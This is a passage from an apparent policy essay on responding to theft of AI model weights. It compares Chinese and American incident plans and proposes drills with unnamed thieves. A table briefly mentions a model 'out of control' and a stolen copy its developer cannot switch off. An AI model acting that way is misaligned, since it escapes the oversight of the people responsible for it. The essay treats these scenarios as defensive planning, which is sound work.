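| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests; watching for suspicious queries | Hotlines, staff interviews and intelligence on planned thefts | Complete logs of outgoing traffic |
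| Response and rescue | Restricting access to the model; reporting the incident | Halting development and securing weights, for a model out of control | Measures against a copy that the developer can't switch off |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Reviews that don't assign blame; exercises based on past incidents | Updating plans after drills | Checking whether the thief could return |

China's framework has a clearer place for recovery, which matters after a theft because the same intruder may try again. A review that doesn't assign blame might also persuade an employee to admit to sharing a password. The severity levels could spare officials the kind of debate that slowed the European exercises, if a theft without visible damage ranks high enough.

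The Chinese guidelines are mainly for AI service providers, and existing Chinese rules mostly cover content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues focus more on preventing catastrophes than on limiting losses afterwards. Their main response measure, suspending access to a dangerous model, works only on the developer's own copy, and the American proposal has the same weakness. China has as much reason as the United States to fill this gap, since its developers' unreleased models are worth stealing too.

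A drill could test both kinds of plan. Players would start with incomplete logs, a developer worried about its share price and a disclosure deadline four business days away. They would have to find the real draft orders and call the real duty officers, and observers would time each step. Companies are willing to attend such events. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior security executives, including one from OpenAI, to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on using AI agents in cyber defense (US Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026).

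The organizers should run the drill several times with the same evidence but a different thief each time, and not tell the players who the thief is until the end. If a group's first-week decisions would have been disastrous against any of those thieves, the plan needs to change.
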